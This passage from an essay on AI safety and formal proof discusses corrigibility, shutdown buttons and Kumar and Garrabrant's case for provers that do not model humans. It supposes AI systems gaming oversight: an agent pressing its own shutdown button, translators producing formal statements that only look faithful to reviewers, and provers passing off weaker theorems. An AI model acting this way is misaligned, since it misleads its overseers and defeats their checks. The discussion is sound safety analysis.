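This helps only with faults that have a short proof. An agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button is not a trivial object, and it satisfies a reasonable-looking theorem about manipulation. Soares and colleagues noticed this problem because they knew what they wanted from the button. Even a squeezing argument, like Kreisel's for logical validity, would need principles about corrigibility that everyone accepts. The conflict between requirements 4 and 5 suggests that people don't have them yet.

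### Provers without models of people

Some proposals for safe AI involve systems that can prove theorems without any knowledge of what people want. In 2019 Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* for more research on AI systems that don't model human preferences or thinking. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes STEM AI, a related proposal for a system that works only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics and learns as little as possible about people.

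One of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons is that people could check such a system's work more independently. They imagine an AI system that designs a city's transit network. If it has learned what people approve of, its design may look good because it is good or because the system knows what looks good. If it knows only about transit, a design's looking good is stronger evidence that it is good. They compare the second system to a student who has studied the subject instead of past exams.

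An AI translator that has learned to satisfy human reviewers may produce formal statements that look faithful, with reassuring names and comments. A system that has no information about reviewers cannot optimize for that appearance.

A STEM AI that doesn't model humans can't tell what a conjecture was supposed to mean. Kumar and Garrabrant mention theorem proving as a task that doesn't depend on people once somebody has specified it, but they concede that nobody knows how to automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modeling humans. Suppose a STEM AI is asked to prove the formal claim that some utility function gives a robot no reason to resist shutdown. A constant utility function is enough to prove it. To recognize that this misses the point, the AI would have to know that the programmers also want the robot to do something useful.

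Such a system could still report facts that don't depend on anyone's intentions: that the hypotheses contradict each other, that a constant function satisfies the conclusion, or that the proof never uses the property P. Someone would have to decide whether any of these is a problem. For most Erdős problems, they could look up a definition or an old paper, but for a conjecture about "corrigible" systems, they would have to ask the people who use the word, who may disagree about what it means.

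It is also difficult to keep information about people out of a prover. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers. Mathlib contains names, comments and conventions that people chose for other people, so a prover trained on it would learn something about what mathematicians find natural. Removing the names and comments would leave the prover with fewer clues about a statement's purpose.

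Unlike STEM AI, the AI systems behind most of the large proofs of 2026 are general-purpose models trained on human writing. This gives them a better chance of guessing what a conjecture's author meant, and they can sometimes point out when a formal statement fails to capture that meaning. But the same knowledge would help a system that couldn't prove the intended statement write a weaker one that its readers would accept.
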